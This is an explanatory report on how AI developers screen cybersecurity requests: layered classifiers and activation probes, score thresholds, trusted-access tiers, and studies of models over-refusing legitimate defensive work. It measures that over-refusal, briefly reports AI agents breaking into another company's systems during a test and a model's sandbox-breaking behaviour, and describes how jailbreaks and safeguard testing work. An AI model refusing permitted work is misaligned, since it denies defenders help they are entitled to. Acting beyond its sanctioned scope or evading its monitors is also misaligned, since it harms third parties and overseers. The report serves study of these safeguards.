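# Co-designing AI safeguards with the security research community

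## How AI models screen cybersecurity requests

Co-design of AI safeguards means that people who do security work help decide what an AI model will and will not do for its users. This matters because the strongest models have become good at finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model with comparable strengths, to the public that June. Both companies use safeguards for such models, meaning any measures that limit misuse, from training the model to reviewing logs later.

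The same safeguards also block people with honest reasons for asking. Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

People who do security work are the most likely to run into the checks. Network defenders monitor an organisation's systems and fix weak points. Incident responders work out what an intruder did after a break-in, often by taking apart the intruder's software. Authorised penetration testers break into a client's systems under contract to show the client where it is exposed. Bug hunters search other people's software for flaws and report them, often for a reward. Open-source maintainers look after code that anyone may use, and assess and fix the flaws that others report. The restrictions affect these groups unevenly. In July 2026 Anthropic published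 rules for Fable 5 that sort cyber uses into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The rules class log analysis, patching and incident response as benign, but place penetration testing and bug hunting in a category that the company expected to block.

### One request, two purposes

The ability to write exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to get into a system, is dual use, meaning it is useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, a penetration tester working for a hospital might ask a model for a working exploit for the software that holds patient records. She needs it to show that an outsider could reach the records, so that the hospital will accept the disruption of taking the system down for repair. A criminal who wants to lock the records and demand a ransom could ask for the same exploit in the same words, and any answer that helps the tester would help the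 criminal equally.

Security testing and an attack differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", as Anthropic put it in July 2026. A model can't confirm either from the request. It can't see a tester's contract, so it has only her word that she is authorized.

Much more ordinary tasks can be ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the first step in a repair or an attack. Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, set out a scale of rising risk in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026). A request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes little to an attack. If the user also wants an exploit for whatever the scan finds, the model is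 doing the main technical work. If the user then wants the model to find targets and run the exploit against them, it is carrying out nearly the whole attack.

The point on that scale at which a model should stop is a matter of policy, and current models apply their policies inconsistently. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening words. All three models refused one and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content and disregarding the user's stated purpose. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) instead proposes basing refusals on the setting in which a model is working. In its benchmark, refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request rather than the setting. It recommends that models always refuse offensive work in certain settings,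 including government, healthcare and the power grid.

A rule based on a request's content treats a security tester and a criminal the same way, and a rule that protects hospitals also blocks a hospital's own tester. To treat testers and criminals differently, a developer needs to know something about the person asking. Trusted-access programmes therefore give vetted users a more capable model or looser filters. In OpenAI's September 2026 tests, Astra completed 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks under standard settings and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders.

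### The layers of safeguards

Developers use several safeguards together because they do not expect any one of them to stop every harmful request. A harmful request has to get past all of them, but each one can also block legitimate requests.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which shapes the model itself. Developers typically write a detailed policy, as Linder and colleagues describe, and then train the model on human-written and synthetic examples derived from it until the model declines what the policy forbids. The policy's wording therefore affects the model's behaviour. OpenAI switched off the outer layers and tested its models against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, since OpenAI had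 built the prompts to defeat earlier models.

Developers surround the model with filters, usually called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they score as harmful. Running a powerful classifier over every message would be expensive, so Anthropic and OpenAI both screen in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that needs little computing power and checks all traffic using the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Together, the two stages add about 1% to computing costs. OpenAI's first stage for Astra is a fast check that determines only whether a conversation touches cybersecurity or biology. A second model then determines which part of OpenAI's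 list of threats an answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. For some uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations while it writes an answer, and can pause the output until a separate check clears it.

When a system blocks a request, it can fall back to a weaker model. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page introduced a fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex that sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. From its launch on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic reported at the time that its safeguards, which also cover biology and other subjects, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In mid-2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could see a message saying that a request needed additional safety checks, and OpenAI let them retry with a faster, possibly less capable model. Fallback works well for someone whose harmless question triggered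 the filter, but it helps penetration testers much less because they need the capability that the filter withholds.

Account controls restrict customers rather than individual requests. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, current in November 2026, a customer whose suspicious activity passes a set threshold can temporarily lose access to the model. If a company that builds on OpenAI's models attaches a separate identifier to each of its end users, OpenAI can cut off one person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. The restriction lasts seven days, but customers who think it is a mistake can contact support to have it lifted sooner. OpenAI can also move an account to stricter blocking, invite its owner to apply for trusted access, or ban it. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use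 work it would do for others. The system card describes acting against whole accounts as "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field.

The outermost layer reviews traffic after the fact. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for 30 days, and has promised not to train new models on it. Reviewers can search these logs for attacks spread over many requests and for legitimate requests that the filters wrongly stopped. Linder and colleagues point out that a judgement on one exchange can miss a campaign whose steps each look minor, citing GTG-1002, a real attack that Anthropic documented in 2025. Anthropic cannot take back an answer that a user already has, but it can use the logs to close the account and improve the next version of the filter.

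### Scores, thresholds and the safety margin

A filter scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold set by the developer. On a scale from 0 to 1, a question about firewall settings might score 0.02, a request to check a login page for flaws 0.4, and a request for a working exploit 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the exploit request, while a threshold of 0.3 would also block the login check.

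Lowering a filter's threshold produces more false positives, which are legitimate requests that the filter blocks. E-mail providers have long faced the same trade-off. *Spam filter analysis* notes that a provider can reduce the rate of missed spam to zero by blocking every message, but this also rejects all the genuine mail. For a given filter, a developer can only choose a threshold somewhere between blocking everything and blocking nothing.

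Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters strictly enough to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. These requests form a safety margin, which helps the filter miss fewer harmful ones. The margin also means that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter unlocks requests that would have done little damage anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Some false positives are therefore errors that Anthropic would like to correct, while others are intended, and a blocked user cannot tell which kind they have encountered.

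In a hypothetical set of 100,000 security requests, 500 are harmful and 99,500 are legitimate. One filter setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. A stricter setting catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 15% of the legitimate ones.

| Invented example | Standard setting | Stricter setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 475 | 495 | 20 more |
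| Harmful requests missed | 25 | 5 | 20 fewer |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 4,975 | 14,925 | 9,950 more |

Even at the standard setting, more than 90% of blocked requests are legitimate. This is because harmful requests are rare, at one in 200, not because the filter is bad. A small error rate on the many legitimate requests produces more blocks than a high detection rate on the few harmful ones. If 5,000 of the 100,000 requests were harmful, the standard setting would block 4,750 harmful requests and the same number of legitimate ones.

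The stricter setting blocks nearly 500 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on facts the table doesn't include. It is a poor trade-off if the 20 extra harmful requests come from amateurs who could find the same help elsewhere, but most people would accept it if one of those requests would have led to an attack on a power grid. Linder and colleagues stress that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the total harm, which gives a developer some reason to worry about the last few per cent of harmful requests. But the benefit to defenders is easy to undercount because it comes in small amounts spread over many users.

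The example also assumes that false positives are spread evenly, which is not true of real filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test in which a filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam set and 26% of those from a much harder, expert-level set. The gap may be a different size in security, but it probably exists there too, because a specialist's legitimate questions look more like an attacker's than a beginner's do. The average false-positive rate can therefore look tolerable even when the rate is far higher for the practitioners who most need the model.

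Besides adjusting the threshold, a developer can build a better filter. In the same chemistry work, larger filters generally made fewer errors on specialist questions than smaller ones that were equally resistant to jailbreaks. The newest public evidence on cybersecurity is consistent with this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in the company's early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. The figure counts all blocks, so it only roughly indicates how far the number of false positives fell. Penetration testing and exploit writing remained off limits, and such requests still went to Opus 4.8.

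Such improvements do not change the filter policy, the third thing that can be adjusted. This policy sets out in writing which kinds of request a filter should block, for whom, and how cautiously. Even a perfectly accurate filter would stop the hospital's tester if the policy required it to block exploits for everyone.

### Four degrees of outside involvement

Developers often say they work with the security community on safeguards, but the arrangements they describe this way differ a good deal in how much influence they give outsiders.

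The weakest form of co-design is consultation, in which a developer asks people for their views but remains free to ignore them. Anthropic published its July 2026 rules with an email address for criticism. In biology, where the same problem arises, OpenAI brought 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders together for two days to refine its understanding of the threats. Consultation can change a policy considerably, but only if the developer is persuaded.

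Testing the safeguard takes more skill and usually more access. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty in which more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Four private firms tested Astra for OpenAI and received feedback on which layer had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI asked the firms to look for behaviour that its policies were meant to block, so they could show that a filter failed to enforce a rule, but the exercise did not cover whether the rule blocked too much.

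Practitioners can help write the rule by working on the policy text or on the labelled examples a developer uses to train the filter. The method of Linder and colleagues illustrates this. Experts wrote requests ranging from routine defence to open attack and rated each by its technical substance. The group then looked for pairs that looked alike but seemed to deserve different treatment, and used the disagreements to redraw its categories. Developers can choose whether to adopt the resulting framework. In June 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. This scale is closer to a working rule, but it grades a filter's failures and does not settle what the filter should block.

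Co-design goes furthest when the developer shares the decision with practitioners. They would hold a vote or a veto over what the filter blocks, or the developer would bind itself to follow an agreed procedure when the two sides differ. OpenAI kept the decision on Astra internal. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation that seeks the highest level of access. This gives a government, rather than practitioners, a say in who gets past the filter.

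Security researchers co-design a safeguard in the full sense only when they help write the rule or share the decision. Consultation and testing can make a safeguard work much better, but the developer still decides alone what it should do.

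## Why developers filter strictly and exempt vetted users

OpenAI and Anthropic defend their filters with much the same argument. The strongest models can find and exploit software flaws that most experts could not. A filter reads the text of a request, which can't prove that the writer has permission to attack anything. The companies therefore block a wide range of security requests by default and lift the block for people whose identity and purpose they can check.

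### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise, about capability, rests on test results that have changed quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking puzzles. A newer model scored 76% that November, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models' Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers*. By September 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra on real, well-protected software. In one expert-led assessment, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In another test, on recently disclosed flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found and used two others.

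The seller ran these tests on its own product, but a government body has since reached a similar result. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models on its hardest simulated company network. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute's own account, adds that the models ran with their safeguards off and no one defending the network. The result is therefore good evidence of what an unfiltered model could do for an attacker, though a defended network would be harder to break into. None of these tests directly compares the models with human experts. But experts have searched Chrome's code for years, and a model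 that still finds serious flaws there is probably better at that task than most people in the field.

OpenAI draws a broader conclusion from the second premise, that a request does not reveal its writer's authority. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it argues that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access.

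In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI asked its model for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Under default settings, the filter flagged the chat, or the model offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a site runs an affected version. With trusted access, the model built a vulnerable test server and an exploit that worked against it. The same model declined to try the exploit on a live address, and only the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise its programme, but they show how the answer to one request can depend on what the company knows about an account.

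A third premise is that defenders have limited time. OpenAI rejects withholding dangerous abilities from everyone because it expects others to offer them anyway, though withholding them might be the safest policy if nobody else could build such models. When it launched its programme in February 2026, OpenAI predicted that many models with strong cyber skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. By August it described a "narrowing window" in which defenders could prepare. On this view, each month that defenders have a capability attackers lack gives them a chance to repair software before the attacks begin.

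These premises justify strict filtering with exemptions only if vetting works reasonably well. The developer has to tell genuine practitioners from impostors, and then make sure the approved person is still the one using the account. A vetted account is worth stealing because whoever controls it gets the looser filters, so the programmes require strong logins and usually require customers to let the developer keep their traffic for review. *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI's application form as of late November 2026, acknowledges that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and treats them as one layer among several.

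The developers also have commercial reasons to favour this arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and a filter that stops security work creates demand for a product that permits it. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute any of the premises. Anthropic, for its part, charged nothing extra to join its programme in July 2026. OpenAI's stated reason for accepting some blocked defensive work is the danger of misuse. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told journalists that without safeguards Astra's capabilities "could also make attackers more effective" (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

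### The earlier proposal of differential access

The idea of giving defenders a head start is older than either company's programme. Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called it "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). They proposed three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities. Under "promote access", a developer makes a low-risk capability widely available and encourages defenders to use it. Under "manage access", different users get different levels of capability. "Deny by default" reserves the most dangerous capabilities for a small number of defenders. Ee and colleagues wanted defenders to have priority in all three, so that they could prepare for adversaries gaining similar capabilities.

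Under the proposal, developers would consider both what the model can do and who the defender is. A bank with a large security team can use a tool that finds hundreds of flaws, while a small charity may need a finished product that fixes them. The defenders' head start does little good if they can't fix the flaws they find before attackers catch up.

OpenAI announced a plan along these lines in December 2025. The company said it would prepare for each new model as if the model might reach "High", the cybersecurity rating below Critical in its safety framework, and that it intended to offer defenders enhanced capabilities.

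### OpenAI's programme, February to November 2026

OpenAI launched the plan as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would face fewer safeguards in security work. Teams that needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI continued to forbid everyone from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised tests.

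In April, OpenAI began expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less often. It could also analyse compiled software for flaws or malicious behaviour without the original source code. OpenAI at first limited this model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might restrict customers who use "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps no copy of their traffic, because it would have little ability to detect misuse.

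OpenAI said it wanted clear, objective criteria for admission, which it hoped to automate over time, because it did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The first members it named were mostly large companies; *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Smaller specialists such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep received some of the $10 million in usage credits OpenAI had set aside for defenders. American and British government institutes also got GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

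OpenAI divided access into three levels in May. The default version of GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards. Approved members of the programme could use GPT-5.5 with looser filters for tasks such as analysing malware, sorting reported flaws by urgency and checking that a repair works. The filters still blocked credential theft, the deployment of malware, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a network or keeping access to it. The third level was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered as a preview to defenders of critical infrastructure for authorised penetration testing and similar work. Its main advantage over GPT-5.5 was that it refused fewer requests, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable.

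The wider access came with stricter account rules. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login, which stops fake login pages from capturing what a thief would need to get in. Organisations could instead attest that their company-wide login had the same protection.

#### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI had meanwhile started Daybreak, a wider cyber-defence initiative, in May (The Hacker News, 2026). On 10 August the company organised access within the initiative into two tiers. At the time, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

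OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, as the right starting point for most defenders. Blue gives them general-purpose models, which then included GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public versions' filters. Defenders can use it for work such as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, responding to incidents and testing fixes. But the models keep their refusal training, so Sol would still refuse some requests, such as a penetration test of a live system. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, Blue access raised the share that Sol completed only from 1.5% to 2%.

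Daybreak Red deals with that second layer by providing a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which launched with the tier. OpenAI gave it extra training in finding unknown flaws and building exploits, and trained it to refuse fewer high-risk requests. The company intended it for authorised vulnerability research, security testing and proving that a flaw is exploitable.

Individuals and organisations could apply for either tier. OpenAI checked their identity, restricted them to approved uses, monitored their activity and required legal attestations. From 1 September, every individual account in Daybreak also needed a hardware security key, a physical device the user must have to log in.

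Looser safeguards also carry a risk even when the customer is honest, because the model may go further than its user intended. OpenAI's own agents had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI advised Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments, specify which systems the model was allowed to access, and use an automatic reviewer that can stop destructive actions before the model carries them out.

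#### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

Three days before introducing the two tiers, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of skill in Astra. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and set out a staged release. Everyone would get Astra with strict safeguards. A small group of testers would be the first to use it for advanced security work, followed by Daybreak Blue members. This departed from the usual pattern because vetted members were not guaranteed the newest model's full abilities at release.

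OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services on 3 September, the day the company released Astra. This partly addresses the concern that only rich organisations would benefit, although the sum includes OpenAI's own discounted products.

The newest addition is a specialised model released on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says it finds exploitable flaws, helps to fix them and stays within the scope that researchers set. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a software directory listing, says each organisation needs further approval beyond Red membership, along with a single company login protected by multi-factor authentication. It also relays a report that OpenAI planned to start with selected customers and extend the model to all Red customers later.

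As of late November 2026, a customer can move up from the filtered public models to Blue, then Red, then GPT-6 Cyber. Members now include government bodies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (17 November), NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens in a month (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

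### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic began with a much narrower scheme. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave chosen companies access to Claude Mythos, a model the public could not use. As Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026), the purpose was to let them prepare their defences. This was close to the "deny by default" approach of Ee and colleagues. Companies like these write or run software that vast numbers of people depend on, so when one of them repairs a flaw, it protects all those people. Defenders outside the group had to wait for the repairs.

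When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, it kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) said both Anthropic and OpenAI were converging on selective access, which let them control their most capable models and still sell them. It also noted that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

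For its other models, Anthropic already ran the Cyber Verification Program, which in July had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* set out two categories of blocked activity. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have almost no defensive purpose, and they stayed blocked even for members. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, were open to members with a legitimate reason. Because there was only one level, a firm that only analysed malware applied for the same exemption as a penetration-testing firm.

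In October, Anthropic replaced that single level with three tiers and extended the programme to its Mythos models. The table shows the rules as of 2 December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
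| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations on any paid plan | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Account security | Multi-factor login; access keys for software replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The Red Team conditions, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
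| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

Anthropic's three tiers all contain the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but differ in how much the safeguards allow, whereas OpenAI gives Daybreak Red members a model it trained specially for security work. Anthropic prohibits members at every tier from using the models for mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. It also keeps the filters for other fields, such as biology, on at every tier.

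Members must let Anthropic retain data from the programme so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access, the lowest tier, will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who copies them.

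Anthropic intends Specialized Access for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. The US government is involved in reviews for this tier, and Anthropic wants applicants to explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the tier without a new review for current models. Below this tier, Anthropic considers where an applicant operates and whom it ultimately serves, which can exclude some defenders altogether.

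These programmes assume that the filters on the public models are good enough to make a general release safe. But on 30 November 2026, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If a company considers its filters too weak, loosening them for vetted users does not solve the problem, because everyone else would still be using the same model behind those filters.

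OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have the most detailed published schemes of this kind, though other companies have made related offers. In April 2025, Google gave selected organisations an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, for research, and Meta launched the Llama Defenders Program, which gave partners early access to security tools. Both offers had a narrower purpose than a tiered exemption from the filters on a general model. Microsoft received early access to Mythos through Glasswing. Anthropic's approved customers can now also use any of the three tiers through Microsoft's or Google's cloud service.

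### How a small testing firm would get access

A hypothetical four-person firm, including three penetration testers, has agreed to test a hospital's patient-records system. It wants to use Claude to write exploits. Defense Access does not cover that work, so the firm needs Red Team Access from Anthropic.

The owner first sets up an API account under the firm's e-mail domain, because Team plans, which would otherwise suit a company of four, qualify only for Defense Access. She submits one application for the whole company, with its legal name, address and registration number, and verifies her own identity. She also describes the work and attests that the firm meets the security conditions. Most of these conditions are already routine for a large company, but a four-person firm may have to buy laptops for staff who use their own, install controls on outbound network traffic and arrange background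 checks on longtime colleagues.

She then has to prove that the firm does what it claims. An established firm needs only one recognised credential, such as accreditation from CREST, an industry body for security testers, or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. This firm has neither, so it uses a separate route for smaller companies and must meet every requirement. It must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services, and have at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a client reference, a test report or a statement of work from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed. A tester who works alone could not meet these conditions, and Anthropic would offer them only individual Defense Access.

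Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warned in early December that high demand was causing delays. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access in the meantime, it can start with that. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

After approval, the owner must still create a separate workspace in the firm's account, assign the programme to it and add the three testers. Only people on the team she named in the application may join, so she can't bring in a freelancer for a busy month without further arrangements. Anthropic's instructions are also inconsistent about access keys. Applicants attest that they replace their keys every seven days, but the set-up steps require a Red Team workspace to have such keys turned off.

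The firm still may not use Claude on the hospital's systems. Membership covers only internal work on the firm's own code and infrastructure, and bug hunting that its staff do independently. If the firm uses the model for a client without separate permission, it breaks the programme's terms and can lose its membership. The owner files a second application to run a "managed service". She explains who will operate the model and what clients will receive, gives a security contact, and names the company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The two approvals together take three weeks or more, so she would have done better to apply before signing the hospital's contract.

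Once Anthropic approves the service, the testers can ask Claude for the exploit that the public version would have blocked. They have to operate the model themselves. The hospital can see a finished report that the firm's staff have reviewed, but it cannot write prompts or read the model's raw output. Anthropic retains the traffic, so details of the hospital's weaknesses could end up in Anthropic's records, and the hospital will probably want to agree to that in advance. Anthropic also warns that its filters sometimes stop work that a tier allows, so the testers may still be blocked occasionally.

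Anthropic learns much more about the firm from the checks, but little about this particular job. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, whereas Anthropic's list of evidence for testing firms includes no such confirmation for each new client. The sample contract or report shows that the firm has done real work before. When a tester enters the hospital's address, Anthropic still relies on the firm's word that the hospital agreed, although it now knows which firm it is trusting and can withdraw access if the firm abuses it.

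Red Team Access may also not be enough, because Anthropic reserves authorised attacks on critical infrastructure for Specialized Access, and many governments count healthcare as critical infrastructure. But Anthropic's examples for that tier are power grids, flight systems and payments between banks, whose failure could affect a whole country. A single hospital's record system seems to fall below that level. If the filter still treats it as critical infrastructure, the firm will need to apply for Specialized Access, where the US government takes part in the review.

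At OpenAI, the same firm would start with Daybreak Blue and request Red for its exploit work. An individual tester could also apply for Red, which Anthropic's equivalent tier does not allow. OpenAI has a separate partner programme that lets approved firms use Daybreak models in managed services and customer engagements, so here too the firm would need more than its own membership before starting work on the hospital's systems.

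## Why practitioners say the filters hurt defenders

The hypothetical testing firm would wait weeks for permission to do work that its client has already approved. Practitioners complain about such delays, but they object mainly to the filters themselves. Defenders handle attack code every day, so a filter that detects attack code often blocks them. Each refusal delays them, and they have little time to spare during a break-in. Practitioners think the filters hinder attackers much less, because attackers can lie to a filtered model or run one without filters.

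### Why defensive requests look like attacks

A defender usually has to understand an attack before stopping it, which can mean asking a model the same questions a criminal might ask. An incident responder might paste an intruder's commands into a model and ask what they did. A malware analyst might ask how a program survives a restart, and an engineer who writes detection rules needs to know what an exploit looks like as it crosses the network.

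Defenders sometimes have to carry out an attack themselves. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A Ukrainian news report that quotes him, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), adds that an apparent flaw may be practically out of reach or depend on a rare configuration. A researcher therefore builds a controlled attack to judge how urgent the repair is, then runs it again afterwards to check that the update works. Under a policy that lets people find and fix flaws but blocks exploits, researchers can't use the AI to build the attack for either test.

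O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. That claim is a little too strong, because many flaws take a lot of extra work to exploit. Still, a refusal rule that tries to separate the two can fail in both directions. Linder and colleagues point out that a model may block a harmless defensive task and still help an attacker who has hidden the purpose of a request.

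Some practitioners think that wide access would favour defenders overall. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they release it. He also expects defenders to gain more from the new tools, because a skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, while defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

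Saxe's argument depends on defenders acting faster. An attacker can use a new flaw at once, but a defender benefits only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Saxe wants developers to make strong cyber capabilities widely available in their hosted models, then monitor use, detect abuse and respond rapidly. He would keep some safeguards, but rely less on filters and more on account controls and log review.

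### What tests of over-refusal have found

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, is the most detailed public measurement of the problem. The team collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had approved the whole exercise, so the team counted every refusal as a failure to help a legitimate user. Refusals included flat denials, advice to consult a professional, and answers too general to act on. The study covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B.

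| Requests | Share that the models refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With the claim removed by rewriting | 13.7% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
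| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The attack vocabulary consisted of 11 words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Requests that contained at least one of them were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest. However, the percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such a word, and that these accounted for roughly one in eight refusals.

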